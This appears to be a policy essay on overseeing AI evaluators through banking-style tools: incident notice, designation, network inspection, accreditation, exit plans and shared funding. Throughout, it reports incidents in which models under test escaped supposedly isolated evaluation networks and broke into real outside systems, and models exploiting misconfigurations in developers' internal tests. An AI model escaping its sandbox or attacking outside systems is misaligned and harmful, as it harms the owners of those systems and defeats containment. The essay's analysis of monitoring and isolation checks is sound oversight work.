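The biggest weakness of a notification rule is that no deadline starts until somebody notices an incident. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would have caught the incidents. A notification rule would have shortened the final weeks of confusion, but not the six months before them when nobody had noticed the incidents.

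Sending these notices would cost very little. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and two other regulators estimated that a notice takes up to three hours of staff time, or at most $600 even at $200 an hour. In this case, Irregular would have sent four notices and the developers another four, at a total cost of under $5,000. The regulators expected only about 150 reportable incidents a year across American banking.

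OpenAI promised in August to set up clearer processes for giving notice of incidents and to discuss shared practices with other developers and evaluators. The American bank regulators considered a voluntary notice scheme and concluded that it would not achieve what they wanted. Voluntary notice seems even less promising among AI developers because they compete so fiercely.

### METR and Irregular as candidates for designation

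The European test for designating critical providers would rule out AI evaluators at the first step. It counts only firms that use a provider for a "critical or important function", and a missed evaluation would not seriously harm a developer's business or customers. The rest of the test could apply if lawmakers widened that definition to include work whose failure could harm the public.

The share of firms that use the provider must then reach 10 per cent. The table applies this threshold to METR and Irregular, with Transluce for comparison, counting past clients as well as current ones. The seven developers are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The last column shows the figures if a regulator also counted five other developers, perhaps from China.

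| Evaluator | Known clients | Share of seven developers | Share of twelve developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 6 | 86% | 50% |
| Irregular | 4 | 57% | 33% |
| Transluce | 1 | 14% | 8% |

METR and Irregular pass the test easily, but with seven developers Transluce also passes, because of a six-week project with one company. If the regulator added five more developers, Transluce would fail without having changed at all. One customer more or less changes the share by 14 percentage points when there are seven developers, compared with 0.025 points in a sector of 4,000 banks.

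Asset size works no better. An evaluator that tested only Anthropic and OpenAI might cover less than 10 per cent of the developers' combined assets, because that total includes Amazon's warehouses, which have nothing to do with how dangerous a model is. Computing power used for training would be a better measure, but the developers would have to disclose it.

The thresholds for substitutability would let a single developer's answer decide whether an evaluator meets them. If one of the seven developers reports that replacing METR would be highly difficult, that is 14 per cent, which is enough for METR to meet the threshold, but METR could miss it if none does. A developer could therefore tailor its answer to burden an evaluator it finds awkward or spare one it likes.

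Britain's test doesn't require this calculation. It is based on whether a failure could threaten financial stability, and an AI version might substitute public safety or justified confidence in safety claims. There is a good case for including METR on confidence grounds, because a scandal there would cast doubt on its reports about several competing developers. It also holds records of how two rivals' models attacked real systems. The case for Irregular is stronger on safety grounds, because it runs models from at least four developers with their filters off. The nine incidents did limited damage, at least by the companies' own accounts, but the test concerns what a failure could do, and these models are getting better at breaking into computer systems.

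Counting the competing developers among an evaluator's clients would probably be fairer than using a percentage. For instance, a regulator could look closely at any evaluator with three or more such clients. Based on public information, that rule would cover METR, Irregular and CAISI, but not a newcomer with one client.

Designation might have prevented the Irregular incidents, because a designated British provider has to map the technology behind each important service. If Irregular and its clients had been required to record which tests were connected to the internet, they might have found that they disagreed about which ones were.

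However, a contract can require the same map without the rest of the regime. Britain took eighteen months to designate its first four providers. The danger that designation is taken as a mark of quality is also greater with evaluators than with cloud companies, because customers can to some extent judge computing for themselves, while an evaluator's product is its judgement. Many readers would read "low risk" from an officially designated evaluator as the government's opinion. Designation would make more sense if a law required developers to act on evaluators' findings, because an evaluator's mistake would then have legal consequences.

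### Attacking the test network

Testing the evaluators' own test environments fits much better, and it wouldn't need many of the few hundred specialists. Checking whether a supposedly sealed network can reach the internet is ordinary security work, which the companies that run practice attacks on banks could do. Brundage and colleagues note that conventional security auditing, unlike safety evaluation, is mature and widely used.

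Anthropic already wants evaluators to verify isolation before every evaluation, and to let the model try to escape first. These checks are sensible, but evaluators run them on their own work. Irregular says it normally checked its invented names too, but it missed one.

A test modelled on the banking ones would also check whether anybody is watching. An outside team could set up an imitation company just outside the network, leave a path open to it, and time how long the evaluator's staff took to notice when something got through, with only a few managers knowing about the test. Anthropic reports that each run in the Irregular cases involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, which left plenty of time to step in. A monitor that alerted an engineer after two hours could have prevented much of the damage.

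An evaluator's clients could share a single inspection of it, like the pooled tests in DORA. An evaluator with four clients would then undergo one inspection instead of four, and the inspector would not depend on any single developer for its fee. A shared inspector can have blind spots too, so developers would be wise to change inspectors from time to time, as British regulators urge banks to do.

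An authority that inspects evaluators should also inspect developers' own networks. When Anthropic reviewed its internal evaluations, it found several misconfigurations that its models had used, although none led to outside systems being compromised. An authority that inspected only evaluators would miss these, and might push developers to move risky tests in-house, where outsiders would know even less about them.

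### Accreditation for dangerous work only

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, lists accreditation among a dozen ways for governments to build a market in evaluations. The case for accreditation is strongest where a mistake can hurt bystanders, as when testers attack banks' live systems. Running a model with its cyber filters off carries a comparable risk. A university group that only reads developers' risk reports should not need accreditation, because its work does not carry that risk.

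Accreditation could cover security, insurance, incident handling and conflicts of interest. Some of these rules already exist. Apollo Research, for example, excludes anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it. An accreditor would find it harder to assess the quality of evaluators' judgements, because nobody can reliably measure which evaluator misses the fewest dangers.

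Accrediting evaluators could take too long. Under the European medical device rules, certifiers waited nearly three years on average for designation. Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos 5.2 within 2026, so an evaluator that waited as long would miss several generations of models. Existing evaluators should be able to keep working while they apply, and developers should not have to use accredited evaluators until there are enough of them.

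### What happened when Meta bought into Scale AI

The event closest to a real exit from a shared AI supplier came in June 2025, when Meta agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang. Scale mainly sold training data, which it made by paying people to label examples and write answers, but it also tested models. Its clients included several of Meta's competitors.

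Google had reportedly planned to spend about $200 million with Scale that year, but within days of the deal the press reported that it was preparing to cut ties. OpenAI confirmed that it was also winding down its work with Scale, but said it had started before the deal. A month later Scale laid off about 200 employees, or 14 per cent of its staff.

Scale's clients worried that a competitor might learn what they were working on, even though nothing at Scale had failed. The fictional Larkfield lost trust in the same way when a developer bought a stake in it. Scale's clients could leave because several large rivals did similar work and wanted more of it. An evaluator's clients would have far fewer alternatives, and some of them might want the same one.

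Developers have also bought companies that make testing software. Anthropic hired the team behind Humanloop in 2025, and OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo in 2026. Humanloop and Promptfoo sold tools for businesses to test their own AI products, so neither deal removed an independent evaluator. Buying Goodfire, which OpenAI reportedly considered, would have removed one.

An AI developer's exit plan for an evaluator can be shorter than a bank's exit plan for a supplier. A change in the evaluator's ownership should trigger the plan, which should require the evaluator to return or destroy confidential material if a competitor buys a stake. The plan should also name a second evaluator. The developer should rehearse with that evaluator on a model that is already public, to make sure the contract, connection and test harness work before they are needed urgently.

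The software escrow that some banks use would be harder to copy. If a developer got hold of its failed evaluator's private tests, it could train its next model on the answers, so a neutral body would have to hold the tests and release them only to the replacement evaluator.

A developer's exit plan should also state, preferably in public, whether the developer would delay a release, limit it to a few customers, or release the model untested if it lost its evaluator. A bank's plan doesn't need to settle this, because a bank that loses its ledger has to replace it, while a developer can release a model without an evaluator. If the plan leaves this decision open, it does more to protect the developer's evaluation budget than to protect other people from an untested model.

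### More evaluators for each developer

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has more than 100 signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories want every leading developer to embed several evaluators and let them say publicly where they disagree. They say the evaluators should be independent, have access similar to that of highly privileged employees, and publish their methods, findings and terms. The evaluators should also be protected from retaliation, with funding that continues after an unflattering report.

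The signatories' conditions address the weakness of evaluators better than anything in banking law. Some signatories work for evaluators, including Transluce, SecureBio and METR, that would get more work if developers agreed, but that doesn't make the conditions unreasonable. OpenAI's four assessors partly meet the demand for several evaluators, though they don't have the access the signatories ask for.

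The letter calls for evaluators "across a range of priority risk areas". If a developer hires one for biology, one for cyberattacks and one for deception, none of the three has a backup. The developer also gets no second opinion on any of these dangers, though the earlier figures on shared errors suggest that one can greatly reduce misses.

The proposal could also increase concentration across the sector. If seven developers each embedded three evaluators, the nine evaluators in the earlier table would have 21 assignments, an average of more than two developers each. With teams of six, like Apollo's at OpenAI, these assignments would require 126 people at any one time, a large part of a workforce of a few hundred. Each developer would depend less on any one evaluator, but more evaluators would hold the secrets of competing developers. The change is probably worthwhile, but it increases the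 need for the register and the network tests.

### Government testers and a common fund

Government institutes don't need developers' money, and they can use classified information about weapons. Thurnherr and colleagues think these institutes suit work that needs high security and independence. They cite a comparison of nine auditing regimes in other industries that found public bodies tend to do more of the checking where risks are high and information is sensitive. But public testing is expensive and does little to help private evaluators grow. A new government can also change an institute's priorities, and every developer would then lose the same tester.

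Membership in a network of institutes doesn't prove that an institute could take over if another closed. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what all ten members of the international network did in its three published joint testing exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute moved from labelling data to designing tasks on fraud and phishing, but there is no record of it running a model. If the leading institutes closed, the others might have good tests but no means of running them.

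Adan and colleagues argue that an evaluator is independent only if it can judge and publish freely, run and repeat its tests, and keep operating. They treat philanthropic grants as money the evaluator controls, but free credits from a provider as something it controls only partly. By that standard, the donations METR receives are safer for its independence than the free use of models it gets from developers.

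A common fund could pay for both. If the 126 people in the example each cost $500,000 per year, the annual total would be $63 million, or $9 million per developer. Anthropic and Accenture together expect to spend more than six times that total in a year. If a law fixed each developer's contribution, no developer could stop funding an evaluator because of an unwelcome report.

Esposito and Zhang give an economic reason for public funding. A company that makes a good test captures only part of its value, because everyone who relies on the results benefits. In their model, the company stops spending when its share of the extra benefit no longer covers the extra cost. For example, spending $1 million on harder questions might give the public $3 million worth of better information. If the company can charge for only a fifth of that, it would earn $600,000, less than it spent, so it doesn't write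 the questions. In their model, good questions also get more expensive as AI improves, because fewer people can write them.

A fund's weakness is that it becomes one more thing everyone shares. If its managers overlooked a danger, no evaluator would get money to study it. Charities could correct this by paying for what the fund neglects, so withdrawing would be a mistake.

The developers' payments could also go through an official who matches evaluators with developers. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that governments broker these relationships. If developers did not choose their evaluators, they could not shop around for lenient ones, whereas medical device makers could under the old European rules.

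Large consultancies would add capacity faster than any fund, since Accenture can hire more people in a year than all the nonprofits employ. But the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions rule out evaluators that have other significant commercial business with developers. A consultancy that earns money from the spread of AI will often have such business, as Andersen had with Enron. Consultancies look more suitable for inspecting networks and security, where the findings are easy to check, than for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

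### Whether outside evaluation is worth protecting

Some people who fear that AI could cause human extinction would rather have fewer evaluators. They argue that a test is useful only if somebody has to act on a bad result, and no law blocks a release when an evaluator objects. They also argue that evaluation uses money and talented people that could go toward campaigning for such a law.

Critics also think evaluations put the burden of proof on the wrong side, because a company building something that might kill a great many people should have to show that it is safe. Evaluations let the company continue until an outsider proves that its product is dangerous, and evaluators admit that they cannot certify a model as safe. Since developers decide who gets access, and many evaluators used to work for them, these critics regard the arrangement as free testing and good publicity for the developers.

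Defenders reply that lawmakers can more easily require outside tests if competent testers already exist. California law and the EU's code already refer to outside assessment. People who want a new restriction usually have to justify it, and evaluators' findings are some of their best evidence. For example, METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace has raised concern about automated research. As for the shared backgrounds, financial regulators also hire from the industry they supervise, because that is where people learn how it works.

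The critics are right that evaluators have little power. When METR wrote that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold, nobody was required to act. But the critics are less convincing about what would happen without evaluators. Developers would still test their own models, and campaigners would have to rely on what the companies chose to reveal.

Their argument also weakens some banking tools more than others. If outside findings change nothing, there is little point in designating evaluators or accrediting their judgement, and doing so might give the developers more credibility than they deserve. But a leaking test network is dangerous whether or not anyone acts on the findings. An inspection of the network and a prompt warning would have helped the owners of the systems that Claude and Gemini broke into, even if the tests themselves were worthless.
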